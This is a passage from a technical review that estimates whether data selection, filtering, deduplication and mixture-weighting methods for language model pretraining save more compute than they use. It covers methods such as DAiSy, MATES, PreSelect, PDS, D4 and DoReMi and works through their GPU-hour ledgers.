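| Similarity, λ = 64 | 3.129 | 46.4% | 43.5 | 2.902 | 51.8% | 126.6 |
| DAiSy, λ = 64 | 3.040 | 48.5% | 43.4 | 2.856 | 54.1% | 130.8 |

At $\lambda = 4$, DAiSy took 17% more GPU-hours than standard training at 124M and 6% more at 720M. Computing gradients accounts for only a small part of this. The similarity baseline computes no utilities, yet its steps took 14% longer than standard ones at 124M, mostly because the machine has to read and pack more documents. That delay is about 0.013 seconds per step at both sizes, so it falls to 3% at 720M, where steps take four times as long. DAiSy's labels and refits add roughly another 3% at both sizes.

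The extra hours account for only a small part of DAiSy's lead. Between the two standard runs, four times the compute lowered the loss by 0.266, so 17% more compute would lower it by about 0.03, whereas DAiSy lowered it by 0.222.

Fan and Jaggi report that DAiSy with $\lambda = 4$ has a token multiplier of 7.6 for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger. These figures overstate DAiSy's advantage, because a larger standard model would have used the budget better. By the same interpolation that showed MATES doing worse than standard training, a standard model of intermediate size would reach 3.299 after about 92 GPU-hours. DAiSy took 33.7, which gives a net compute multiplier of 2.7, excluding the compute for the embeddings.

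The gain also depends on having a target that differs from the corpus. When Fan and Jaggi built the target set from ordinary FineWeb documents drawn evenly from 16 topics, DAiSy's benchmark loss at 124M was between 3.550 and 3.572, slightly worse than standard training. Even with the benchmark target, loss on general web text rose.

### How much of the gain comes from the model?

At $\lambda = 4$, the similarity baseline achieves 90% of DAiSy's loss reduction at 124M and 84% at 720M. The two methods have nearly the same accuracy at 124M. Most of the gain therefore comes from using information about the target text, and very little from using the state of the model.

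Similarity falls behind when selection is stricter. At $\lambda = 64$, it gets 81% of the loss reduction at 124M but only 60% of the gain in accuracy. At 720M, its accuracy is lower at $\lambda = 64$ than at $\lambda = 16$. Part of the shortfall is on tasks outside the target. On LAMBADA, where the model guesses the last word of a passage, the 124M model scored 33.8% after standard training, 25.8% with similarity at $\lambda = 64$ and 30.7% with DAiSy. A fixed score keeps choosing the same kind of document for the whole run, however much of it the model has already read.

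Similarity also does worse when the target is less like the test. With a target of highly rated educational web pages, and $\lambda = 64$ at 124M, the benchmark loss was 3.317 for similarity and 3.150 for DAiSy. In a corpus of six languages, similarity did at best slightly better than standard training with every target Fan and Jaggi tried, while DAiSy lowered the benchmark loss every time. The embedding model may be the cause, since similarity selected a lot of Portuguese and, in some runs, almost no Chinese.

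These results limit how much a model-aware score, one that uses the current state of the model, can help. At 124M and $\lambda = 4$, DAiSy's lead of 0.022 over similarity is equivalent to about 12% more compute on the line between the two standard runs, and DAiSy took 3% more GPU-hours. That gap could be noise in any one pair of runs, but DAiSy had the lower loss in all six pairs in the table. At $\lambda = 64$, the lead is equivalent to about 60% more compute, for the same GPU-hours. DAiSy's model-aware score is therefore worth using, because it takes almost no more GPU-hours than similarity.

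The case for compute-heavy model-aware scores is much weaker. MATES, aimed at the same five benchmarks, ended at 3.435 after at least 66.5 GPU-hours, while Similarity ended at 3.321 after 32.8. A selector that more than doubles the compute of training has to beat Similarity as well as random text, and MATES did not beat Similarity.

### The embedding pass

The GPU-hours in the table exclude embedding the corpus. A forward pass through the encoder, XLM-RoBERTa-base, takes about $1.9 \times 10^8$ FLOPs per token. The relative scoring compute $s$ is therefore 0.22 for the 124M model and 0.04 for the 720M model, which takes about $4.6 \times 10^9$ FLOPs per trained token.

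Truncation lowers these figures, because the encoder accepts at most 512 tokens and a developer would normally cut longer documents at that point. In one 124M run, DAiSy labelled 13.1 million documents on a quarter of its steps, or about 630 tokens per document on average. Embedding at most 512 tokens of each document covers at most four fifths of the text. The true share is probably nearer 60%, since many web pages are short and a few are very long. That brings $s$ down to about 0.13 and 0.025.

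At $\lambda = 4$, the run draws 134 billion candidate tokens. Embedding them takes about 15 GPU-hours if the encoder uses the hardware as efficiently as training the 124M model does. In the MATES runs, on the same hardware, each later selection round took about 4.6 GPU-hours. That included scoring 21 billion tokens with BERT-base, an encoder of the same depth and width, as well as other work. At that rate, 134 billion tokens would take 29 GPU-hours, which is an upper bound.

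Two outside figures help check the range. *BLISS* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) puts the BERT scoring in a MATES run of 25 billion tokens at $1.46 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs. With five candidates per trained token, that is about $1.2 \times 10^8$ FLOPs per candidate token, close to the $1.1 \times 10^8$ that truncation gives for XLM-RoBERTa. Scoring at scale may be less efficient in practice. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that running a small embedding model and a linear classifier over 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours. At that rate, the candidates for $\lambda = 4$ would take 54 GPU-hours.

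The table gives the 15 to 29 GPU-hour range and its equivalent for $\lambda = 64$. The last column shows how many runs would have to share the embeddings for each run's share of the embedding compute to fall below 5% of standard training compute.

| Run | GPU-hours reported | GPU-hours to embed the candidates | Runs needed to share them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M, λ = 4 | 33.7 | 15 to 29 | 10 to 20 |
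| 124M, λ = 64 | 43.4 | 245 to 470 | 170 to 330 |
| 720M, λ = 4 | 123.5 | 15 to 29 | 3 to 5 |
| 720M, λ = 64 | 130.8 | 245 to 470 | 40 to 80 |

With $\lambda = 4$, DAiSy still needs less compute than standard training when its embeddings are counted. At 124M, a single run including embeddings takes 49 to 63 GPU-hours, or 88 at the slower rate, while standard training would need about 92 to match it. At 720M, the total is 139 to 153 GPU-hours. Extending the same line well past the larger standard run suggests that standard training would need about 360 to match it. That estimate is uncertain, but it would have to be too high by a factor of more than two to change the result.

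With $\lambda = 64$, including the embedding pass can change which model needs less compute. The 124M model with $\lambda = 64$ reached a loss of 3.040, the same as the 720M model with $\lambda = 4$, in 43.4 reported GPU-hours against 123.5. If every candidate is new, the smaller model takes 290 to 510 GPU-hours including embedding, which is two to three times the larger model's total. That is also about what standard training would need, so a single run with selection might well use more compute than standard training.

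A run that goes through the same pool repeatedly embeds each document only once, though. Fan and Jaggi sorted their documents into 16 topic clusters of 3.8 to 9.2 million each, which suggests a pool of 60 to 150 million documents, or 40 to 90 billion tokens. Embedding this pool would take 4 to 20 GPU-hours at any $\lambda$, so DAiSy would win comfortably even with the wide window. But with $\lambda = 64$, the selector would go through the pool more than twenty times and could keep choosing the same documents, which was harmful in Fan and Jaggi's separate tests on a limited pool.

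Reuse makes the overhead small sooner than the last column might suggest, because the embeddings depend on neither the model nor the target. Fan and Jaggi report more than thirty English runs that could share one set, across both model sizes and three kinds of target. Divided among those runs, the embeddings for $\lambda = 4$ take less than one GPU-hour each. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier method, D4, that uses embeddings to remove near-copies and diversify the corpus. Computing its embeddings took about 888 GPU-hours and saved about 4,300 in training, so one use was enough to recover that compute.

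Embeddings that take less compute would help too. *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that simple models based on averaged token embeddings can outperform off-the-shelf embedding models. If that holds for DAiSy, the pass over the corpus would need almost no compute. A developer can also embed less text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks documents by how close they are to benchmark questions, and embeds only a sample of the corpus because comparing billions of documents with every question would take too much compute.

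### Other selectors with low reported overhead

Several other recent papers report small overheads, but some of the figures leave out part of the work or use a baseline other than standard training. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) times its selector, PartitionSel, end to end over 1,000 steps with a 3-billion-parameter model, keeping a quarter of each batch. It calls the overhead negligible because the total time is comparable to that of existing approaches. Those approaches may themselves be slow, so the comparison is weak evidence that PartitionSel adds little time to standard training.

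The pipeline in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, discussed earlier, selects data before training rather than during it, but it shows why every selection stage should be counted. In a run on four billion tokens, the final selection step took 1.1 GPU-hours, or 0.6% of the total, while all the selection stages together took 76.5 GPU-hours, or 42%. The paper's end-to-end totals include every selection stage, but quoting only the 0.6% would greatly understate the compute used for selection.

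BLISS has the most complete compute accounting among the online methods. In each round of 10,000 training steps, a small scoring model assigns weights to documents, and a small stand-in for the main model trains on the weighted documents. BLISS then updates the scoring model to improve the stand-in's performance on a validation set. It also trains the stand-in to match the main model's predictions, so that both benefit from similar text. After 3,000 updates to the scoring model, BLISS uses it to score a fresh fifth of the corpus and keeps the top 20%.

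For a 1-billion-parameter model and 25 billion tokens, training took $17.67 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs and selection another $1.86 \times 10^{19}$, an overhead of 10.5%. Selection includes warming up the two small models, fitting them and scoring the pool, and scoring takes more than four fifths of its compute. At 410 million parameters the reported overhead is 27%, which is probably too high because Hao and colleagues list the same scoring compute at both sizes, although the smaller run's scoring model has only a fifth as many parameters as the larger run's.

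At 410M, average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 45.9% with BLISS and 44.5% with random selection. At a billion, it was 47.9% with BLISS and 46.4% with random selection. These comparisons are at matched tokens, so the random runs used less compute. The larger random run used 2.8 times the compute of the smaller one and scored 1.9 points higher. At that rate, using BLISS's selection FLOPs for standard training instead would have added about 0.4 points at 410M and 0.2 at a billion. That leaves BLISS about a point ahead at equal compute, with an uncertainty of roughly half a point from benchmark size alone.

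## Does filtering the corpus before training pay for itself?

OPUS, MATES and DAiSy repeat at least part of their work in every training run, whereas a developer who filters the corpus beforehand does the work once and then trains as usual. Filters therefore tend to do better than online selectors at equal compute, but how much better depends on the scorer, the number of runs that share its work, and the quality of the corpus before filtering.

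### What the filters measure, and what a scored token costs

The simplest filter prunes documents by perplexity. *When Less is More* found that this worked better than two scores that take more compute. Which documents to discard is less settled. In *Predictive Data Selection*, Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the recipe of CCNet, an older pipeline, which keeps text with low perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. It raised average accuracy by one point over random text. In the medical experiments of Zhao and colleagues, however, TinyLlama learned less medicine from low-perplexity text than from random text. It learned more from high-perplexity text, but also lost more of its general ability.

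Other filters use a large language model to assess quality. Running that model on the whole corpus would take far too much compute, so it labels a sample, and a small model trained on those labels scores the rest. QuRating has the large model compare pairs of documents and trains a rater on the results. Luo and colleagues note that its top-rated pages aren't always the best text to train on, because a corpus made only of them loses variety. FineWeb-Edu rates each page for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5 and keeps pages that score at least 3.

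The filter from DCLM, an open project on building training corpora, uses a much simpler scorer, a fastText classifier. The classifier stores a short list of numbers for each word and word pair, adds up the lists for a document and turns the sum into a probability. Its positive examples are texts of the kind used to teach models to follow instructions. According to Shum and colleagues, words such as "Why" and "Answer:" raise a page's score, and words such as "Posted" and "Comment" lower it.

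DSIR resamples the corpus until it resembles a target set. It counts words and short word sequences in the target and in the corpus, and gives each document the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{corpus}}(x)},$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the document under the corresponding counts. Documents with a large weight enter the training set more often. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning the Query Space*, list the cost as growing in proportion to the number and length of the candidates, with no model gradients.

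Few of these papers report how much compute their scoring uses, but most of these amounts can be estimated from the size of the scorer. Training a billion-parameter model takes about 6 billion FLOPs per token. A fastText classifier with 100-dimensional word vectors does a few hundred operations per word, on a CPU. A perplexity model with 125 million parameters needs 250 million FLOPs per token, or 4% of the training compute. The FineWeb-Edu classifier took a measured 6,000 GPU-hours to score 15 trillion tokens, as mentioned earlier, or 0.4 GPU-hours per billion tokens. Fan and Jaggi needed 3.5 GPU-hours per billion tokens to train their 720M model, so a billion-parameter model would need about 4.8, and $s$ is roughly 0.08.

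| Scorer | $s$ for a 1B model | Selection overhead when keeping a tenth ($\lambda = 10$) |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier or word counts (DCLM, DSIR) | below 0.000001 | about 0% |
| Perplexity under a 125M model | 0.04 | 40% |
| Small encoder with a rating head (FineWeb-Edu) | 0.08 | 80% |
| Rater as large as the model in training | 0.33 | 330% |

Strict filtering with a neural scorer thus takes more compute than is commonly assumed, at least for a small model and a single run. The table also omits the compute used by the large model that judges the sample, which doesn't depend on the size of the corpus and can be substantial.

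Scoring text with little compute doesn't help if the selected text is no better than random text, as DSIR's results show. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models*, compared DSIR with standard training at 50 billion tokens. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 46.7% with DSIR and 47.0% without it at 470 million parameters, and 49.6% against 49.3% at a billion. Fan and Jaggi, who ran DSIR with their benchmark as the target, got a loss 0.07 lower than standard training but an accuracy of 43.1% against 43.2%. Shum and colleagues reprint results on C4 in which DSIR scores 0.1 to 0.2 points below random text. DSIR's token multiplier on accuracy is therefore about 1, so it wouldn't save compute even if scoring took none.

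### A complete ledger for deduplication

Research on deduplication includes one of the few published accounts that measure selection and training in the same unit. SemDeDup embeds every document, clusters the embeddings, and drops documents within each cluster whose embeddings are nearly identical. This catches pairs that an exact-match filter misses, such as the same press release with two different headers. D4 (2023) adds a second step that removes some of the most typical documents in each cluster, leaving a more varied set.

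Luo and colleagues' figures for D4, about 888 GPU-hours of embedding against some 4,300 saved in training, leave a net saving of about 3,412. The saving came from reaching the baseline's perplexity in about 20% fewer update steps, which implies the rest of the ledger:

| | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Standard training | about 21,500 |
| Training on the selected text | about 17,200 |
| Embedding | about 888 |
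| Total with selection | about 18,100 |

The token multiplier is 1.25, and the net compute multiplier is 21,500 / 18,100, or 1.19. Embedding adds 5% to the training compute, so selection would have broken even if it had saved only 4% of the steps. With the same pool and the same 20% saving, a run would break even if it took about 4,400 GPU-hours with standard training. A developer with a smaller run would normally start from a smaller pool, though, which would take less compute to embed.

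A saving of a sixth is modest next to the claims for other filters, but it is more reliable because it already accounts for the compute used for selection. The two-point accuracy gain that D4 reports for a 6.7-billion-parameter model comes from a separate matched-token comparison and shouldn't be added to this saving. SemDeDup reports that deduplication took about 1% of training GPU-hours on LAION, a collection of captioned images, but its language results count only training FLOPs and leave out the compute used for deduplication.

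### PreSelect and the tenfold claim

Shum and colleagues make one of the strongest claims for any filter. They report that a billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens chosen by their method, PreSelect, outperformed the same model trained on 300 billion unselected tokens.

The idea behind PreSelect is that some documents separate good models from bad ones. Take $N$ existing models, ordered from the worst to the best by benchmark score, and let $C_i$ be the loss per character of model $i$ on a document. The document's predictive strength is the share of model pairs that its losses put in the right order:

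$$S = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\,[\,C_i > C_j\,].$$

A score of 1 means the better model had the lower loss in every pair. Shum and colleagues used six Llama models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and computed $S$ for 900,000 documents, 300 from each of the 3,000 most common websites. They took about 200,000 documents from each end of the ranking, trained a fastText classifier to tell them apart, and ran the classifier over the whole pool. Wikipedia's share of the text rose from 0.4% to 3.1%.

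Every run in the next table trains a billion-parameter model, and each filter keeps a tenth of a 300-billion-token pool. Accuracy is the paper's average over seven benchmarks. The last column gives the model's bits per character on mathematical text, where lower is better.

| Training text | Tokens | Accuracy | Bits per character, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 billion | 28.1% | 1.023 |
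| Low perplexity | 30 billion | 29.1% | 0.957 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 30 billion | 31.1% | 0.906 |
| DCLM classifier | 30 billion | 31.2% | 0.857 |
| PreSelect | 30 billion | 33.4% | 0.830 |
| Random | 300 billion | 31.3% | 0.892 |

Models trained on 30 billion tokens chosen by the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM classifier match one trained on 300 billion random tokens, and the PreSelect model scores two points higher. The model trained on random tokens still did better on LAMBADA (27.6% against 23.5%) and on the harder half of ARC. Part of PreSelect's advantage comes from MMLU, a broad exam, and RACE, a reading test, where all the scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. PreSelect leads by 1.7 points on a plain mean of the seven listed scores, and by 0.9 without those two benchmarks. The results on mathematical text and code, which don't depend on guessing, are clearer.

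The tenfold figure is too large because it relies on an inefficient baseline. Three hundred billion tokens is about 15 times the usual amount for a billion-parameter model, so the extra random text did little to improve it. The same compute would train a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and Shum and colleagues also ran that experiment. With random text, the larger model scored 34.7%, while PreSelect scored 33.4% with a tenth of the compute. If we interpolate on a logarithmic scale between this run and the small random run, standard training would need about six times the compute that the PreSelect model used for training to reach 33.4%.

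The compute for labelling lowers the figure again. Shum and colleagues call the method lightweight because only the fastText classifier has to run on the full corpus. But all six Llama models had to process the 900,000 labelled documents, which hold roughly 0.8 billion tokens, since random pages in the pool average about 3,500 characters. The models have 135 billion parameters between them, so the forward passes take about $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. Training a billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens takes $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. Unless the team truncated long documents, labelling therefore took about as much compute as training on 35 billion tokens, somewhat more than the training run itself.

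A single run then uses the equivalent of 65 billion tokens, against about 190 billion for the best standard alternative, so the net compute multiplier is about 3. That is still a large saving, and it doesn't count reuse of the classifier, which could serve every later run on the same kind of web text. For the 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, the labelling would add only about 12% to the compute.

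### PDS and the price of a better score

Gu and colleagues' method, PDS, uses more compute to score documents, and they report how much. They ask how giving a document more weight would change the target loss over many training steps, rather than at a single step as gradient-guided online selectors do. They treat this as a problem in optimal control, the theory of steering a system towards a goal over time, with the model's parameters as the state of the system and the document weights as the controls.

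Let $J$ be the loss on the target, which here is LIMA, a set of 1,030 instructions with good responses. The procedure trains a small model for some steps and then works backwards through them, computing a target vector $v_t$ for each step:

$$v_t = v_{t+1} + \nabla J(\theta_t) - \eta\,\nabla^2 L(\theta_t)\,v_{t+1}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \sum_t v_{t+1}^\top \nabla \ell(x;\theta_t).$$

At the last step, $v$ is the gradient of the target loss. At earlier steps, it also accounts for how a change in the parameters would affect later training. With only one training step, the formula reduces to the first-order utility score that GREATS and OPUS start from.

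Solving this for a full corpus is impossible, so Gu and colleagues ran it on 160,000 sample documents with a 160M model, starting from five checkpoints and looking 100 steps ahead from each. They then trained a 125M-parameter scorer to predict the results, used it to rank a pool of 125 billion tokens, and kept 40%. Looking more than one step ahead seems to matter less than the theory suggests. In an ablation, average accuracy was 43.2% for standard training, 44.6% for scores that look one step ahead, and 45.0% for the full method.

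At matched tokens, PDS raised average accuracy from 47.0% to 48.2% at 470 million parameters and from 49.3% to 51.0% at a billion. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Gu and colleagues report that PDS reached the accuracy of standard training with half the training compute. Their ledger for that model is as follows:

| Step | FLOPs ($\times 10^{20}$) | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the sample with the 160M model | 0.49 | 15.2 |
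| Training and running the 125M scorer | 0.063 | 1.5 |
| Selecting the documents | 0 | 0.2 |
| Pretraining the 1.7B model | 5.1 | 144 |

Selection takes about a ninth as much compute as standard pretraining. Counting this compute reduces the speed-up from twofold to $5.1 / (2.55 + 0.55)$, or about 1.6-fold.

The compute listed for the scorer looks too low. It matches one operation per parameter for each of 50 billion tokens, but a forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token, and the candidate pool holds 125 billion tokens. With both corrections, the scorer needs about $0.3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, which raises the compute for selection to nearly a sixth of that for pretraining and lowers the speed-up to 1.5. With either estimate, PDS beats standard training at equal compute for the 1.7B model, even if no other run uses the scores.

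The margin disappears for smaller models. Selection takes the same compute for every model size, so it would take 40% to 57% as much compute as training the 470M model. Standard training gained 2.3 points when the model grew from 470 million to a billion parameters, which took about 2.1 times the compute. At that rate, standard training would need about 1.5 times the compute to gain the 1.2 points that PDS added at 470 million parameters, so a single run with PDS would take roughly the same total compute. Gu and colleagues also tested PDS where text is scarce and reported further savings in data.

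### FineWeb-Edu against FineWeb

In November 2026, Fan and Jaggi tested the most widely used of these filters at matched token counts. They trained the same models for 33.6 billion tokens on random text from FineWeb and, separately, from FineWeb-Edu.

| | FineWeb, 124M | FineWeb-Edu, 124M | FineWeb, 720M | FineWeb-Edu, 720M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, eight benchmarks | 43.2% | 45.1% | 49.0% | 52.2% |
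| Loss on benchmark questions | 3.521 | 3.277 | 3.255 | 3.022 |
| Loss on general web text | 2.887 | 3.093 | 2.590 | 2.814 |

Filtering raised the average benchmark score at both sizes but made the models worse at predicting ordinary web pages. LAMBADA accuracy also fell by more than four points at each size.

Anyone who downloads FineWeb-Edu uses no compute for selection, and the two training runs take the same number of GPU-hours, so filtering is clearly worthwhile for them. The organisation that builds the filter must also count the compute used for scoring. If roughly a tenth of FineWeb passes, getting 33.6 billion training tokens requires scoring about 336 billion. At the published rate, that takes about 134 GPU-hours, compared with 28.8 for training the small model and 116.6 for the large one.

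The standard runs at the two sizes again provide an estimate of how many GPU-hours of unfiltered training would match each filtered model. On accuracy, the 124M model trained on FineWeb-Edu matches a standard run of about 45 GPU-hours, but it used 163 including scoring. The developer would have to spread the scoring over about nine runs to come out ahead. The 720M model matches a standard run of about 250 GPU-hours and used 251, so it roughly breaks even in a single run. On benchmark loss, the equivalents rise to about 104 and 400 GPU-hours, so the larger model comes out ahead in a single run and the smaller one needs two. These estimates rely on a line through only two standard runs, and the figures for the larger model extrapolate beyond the second. Still, building the filter, which many people leave out of the compute total, would take more GPU-hours than the entire training run for a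 model this small.

### A tenfold token saving after the costs

In the continued-pretraining ledger of Zhao and colleagues, counting every stage shrank a tenfold token saving to 3.9-fold in GPU-hours.

The selector is elaborate, which explains the bill. It uses the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's predictions depend on each parameter. Writing $F$ for the Fisher information and $g$ for a document's gradient, the selector computes two versions of the gradient:

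$$g_{\text{anchor}} = F^{1/2} g, \qquad g_{\text{frontier}} = F^{-1/2} g .$$

The anchor version emphasises parameters that the model's existing knowledge relies on, and the frontier version emphasises parameters that are free to change. The selector then searches for a set of documents whose gradients point in many different directions in both versions, so near-copies add little. Choosing documents as a set raised scores on medical questions by 5.5 points, while ranking them one at a time by the same signals raised scores by at most 3.5.

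Zhao and colleagues reduce the compute needed for these gradients by calculating them only for a small set of added parameters, compressing them, and making a single pass over the candidates.

The baseline, which mixed general text into the medical text, also inflates the multiplier. After ten billion tokens of this mixture, the model answered medical questions 2.0 points worse than before any medical training, whereas a billion selected tokens improved its answers by 3.0 points. Random medical text is a better comparison. Four billion tokens of it gained 0.2 points and caused far more forgetting, and training on them takes about 106 GPU-hours, against 69 for the whole pipeline with a billion selected tokens. Selection therefore reduces compute at least 1.5-fold compared with random text. The reduction is probably larger, because the random run never reached the same quality, but the experiment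 doesn't show by how much.

An older study, *Automatic Document Selection for Efficient Encoder Pretraining* (Feng, Xia and colleagues, 2022), measures costs in money, which puts GPUs and CPUs on the same scale. The researchers trained a BERT-size model for a target set of annotated, mostly news-like text. Their selector, which uses only word statistics, picked 2.5 GB from a general corpus of more than a terabyte.

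| | Random text, 60 GB | Selected text, 2.5 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Training | over 800 GPU-hours, about $1,200 | 200 GPU-hours, under $300 |
| Selection | none | 20,000 processor-hours, about $200 |
| Total | about $1,200 | about $500 |

The fourfold saving in GPU-hours shrinks to 2.4-fold in dollars because selection made up 40% of the bill. Counting FLOPs would have put the cost of selection close to zero. Feng and colleagues tested one corpus and one target, and did not repeat the random selection with several seeds.

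### Why filters fare better than online selection

In most of these comparisons, filtering saves more compute than it uses, at least when more than one run uses the scores or the model is large enough. The gradient-guided online methods did much worse, even though the filters are no more sophisticated and several rely on word counts.

One reason is the size of the scorer. A fastText classifier or a 125M scorer stays the same size however large the model being trained, whereas OPUS scores with that model itself. A filter needs only one pass over the corpus, and models of any size can reuse its results. Filtering before training also keeps the training code running at full speed. When Fan and Jaggi applied DSIR's precomputed scores inside the training loop, looking up scores and packing documents made each step 20% slower. Writing the selected documents to disk beforehand would have avoided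 most of that delay.

The text that a filter removes also tends to be bad for every model at every stage. Spam doesn't become useful at step 100,000. Adapting to the model's current state can only add whatever is left after the bad pages are gone, and the available comparisons suggest that this is fairly little. On C4, with 25 billion tokens, Shum and colleagues report these average accuracies over eight benchmarks:

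| | 410M parameters | 1B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.7% | 44.7% |
| QuRating | 43.5% | 45.2% |
| MATES (online) | 44.0% | 45.8% |
| PreSelect | 44.9% | 46.8% |

PreSelect's word classifier beat MATES at both model sizes, although MATES tracks the model during training. Shum and colleagues copied the other methods' results from the MATES paper instead of rerunning them, so a small difference in setup could account for some of the gap. Fan and Jaggi compared methods under the same setup, and filtering beat MATES there too. At 124M, FineWeb-Edu reached 45.1% in 28.8 GPU-hours, while MATES reached 43.6% in at least 66.5. FineWeb-Edu also matched DAiSy at $\lambda = 4$, even though DAiSy's target came from the benchmarks themselves.

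Online selection improved on static filtering when it used little compute and kept only a small share of candidates. With a target of highly rated educational pages and 64 candidates for every document kept, DAiSy scored 46.5% at 124M and 53.1% at 720M, 1.4 and 0.9 points above training on FineWeb-Edu. A static filter therefore gets most of the gain, but not all of it.

### How good was the text before filtering?

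A filter's multiplier depends on the baseline it is compared with, and baselines have improved. Shum and colleagues selected from RefinedWeb, which had already been cleaned with rules and deduplicated. They note that a related method, perplexity correlation, helped on raw web text but not on a well-processed pool. Developers today seldom have to start from raw web text, because they can download FineWeb-Edu or the DCLM corpus. They need to know whether another filter would improve on those.

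PreSelect's advantage is much smaller when the baseline also uses a good filter. The billion-parameter model scored 32.6% with 90 billion tokens chosen by the DCLM classifier, slightly below the 33.4% it scored with 30 billion chosen by PreSelect. That makes $M$ about 3 instead of 10. Labelling adds compute equivalent to training on 35 billion tokens, which lowers the net multiplier for a single run to about 1.4. Even 1.4 is generous, because the 90 billion tokens were the top 30% of the pool, and a developer with a larger pool could have found better text by keeping only the top tenth by the same classifier.

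In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested a second round of selection. They applied DSIR to FineWeb-Edu, targeting seven benchmarks, and trained on 70 billion tokens. On those benchmarks, DSIR gained one point at 1.34 billion parameters and nothing at 3.33 billion. On four other benchmarks, it did worse than a random draw from FineWeb-Edu at both sizes. Matching words to the benchmarks more directly raised the targeted scores by about two to three points, but this is a different kind of gain because the method used the tests to choose the data.

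Kim and colleagues also found that heavier filtering doesn't improve results on every benchmark. They trained 3.36-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens each from C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. The model trained on C4, a lightly filtered corpus from 2020, beat both of the others on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. It also beat the FineWeb-Edu model on two more of the eight benchmarks. An educational filter will therefore have an advantage in an average weighted towards school science, but may not in one weighted towards everyday situations.

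Kim and colleagues also make the largest recent claim for filtering. They continued training a 30-billion-parameter model on either 2 trillion tokens of a production mixture or 200 billion tokens with a filtered web portion. The shorter run gained 3.1 points on MMLU, compared with 4.4 for the longer run, and matched it on a harder version of the test. But they didn't train a model on 200 billion tokens with an unfiltered web portion, so the experiment can't show how much of the shorter run's gain came from the filter and how much the model would have gained from any 200 billion tokens.

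### When filters differ by less than the noise

The gaps between good filters are often no larger than the differences between random seeds. Kim and colleagues repeated each run with three seeds, and the standard deviation was as high as 0.5 points for the average over seven benchmarks and 1.4 points for the average over the other four. DSIR's shortfall of 1.5 points on those four benchmarks at 1.34 billion parameters is about the size of that 1.4-point deviation.

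Most other comparisons in this literature use one run per method. If each run has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the runs are independent, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 0.7, so a gap below about 1.4 points could easily be chance. By that standard, the 0.1-point gap between the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers in Shum and colleagues' experiment is well within chance variation, and the one-point advantage of perplexity filtering over random text is doubtful.

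PreSelect beat the DCLM classifier by 1.3 points at 400 million parameters, 2.2 at 1 billion and 1.7 at 3 billion. FineWeb-Edu beat FineWeb by 1.9 points at one model size and 3.1 at the other, with a large drop in benchmark loss at both. Because each lead recurs across model sizes, neither looks like an accident of the random seed. The evidence that filtered text beats lightly cleaned web text per token is therefore solid, but the ranking among the better filters could change with another seed or set of benchmarks.

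## Does changing the proportions of the data sources pay for itself?

Filters score documents one at a time, but most corpora come in labelled parts, and a developer can also choose how much to take from each. The Pile, an 800 GB corpus used in many of these experiments, combines 22 sources, including web pages, Wikipedia, computer code and research papers. Data mixing gives each source $i$ a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and draws each training sequence from source $i$ with probability $w_i$. The selection overhead comes from extra training runs, usually of small models, that search for good weights, rather than from scoring individual documents.

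Two ways of weighting the data sources require no search. Natural proportions weight each source by its size, which amounts to standard training. Equal proportions give every source the same weight regardless of size. A search is worthwhile only if its weights beat both of these by more than the model would have gained from spending the search compute on training.

### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, introduced the method that most later work compares itself with. It runs in four steps:

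1. Train a small reference model, here with 280 million parameters, on the corpus's default weights.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, on batches drawn equally from all sources. At each step, measure each source's excess loss, which is how much worse the proxy predicts its text than the reference model does.
3. Multiply each source's weight by the exponential of its excess loss, rescale the weights to add up to 1, and scale each source's part of the proxy's gradient by its weight.
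4. Average the weights over all steps, discard both small models, and train the large model on text drawn with the averaged weights.

If two sources start at 0.5 each and have excess losses of 0.5 and 0.1, one update moves the weights to about 0.6 and 0.4. Over the whole run, the proxy is solving

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\,\big[\ell_\theta(D_i)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(D_i)\big],$$

where $\ell(D_i)$ is the average loss on source $i$. The inner maximum puts the weight on the source where the proxy lags furthest behind. As with RHO loss, subtracting the reference loss keeps unlearnable text from attracting weight.

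On the Pile, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with these weights scored 6.5 points higher on five tasks than one trained with the default weights. It reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, a token multiplier of about 2.7. The two small runs took 8% of the large run's FLOPs. Including them, reaching that accuracy took 37.5% + 8% = 45.5% of the default run's compute, a net compute multiplier of 2.2. The score at 75,000 steps comes from a run planned for 200,000, and a run planned for 75,000 would probably have done at least as well.

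The default weights were a weak baseline, though. They are the Pile's hand-set proportions, which give 11% to Pile-CC, its main web source, and 21% to two archives of research papers. DoReMi raised Pile-CC to 61% and cut the two archives to under 1%. On a second corpus, GLaM, the baseline used equal proportions, and one round of DoReMi only matched the baseline. A second round, which needs two more small runs, matched the performance of weights that earlier researchers had tuned on the benchmarks themselves.

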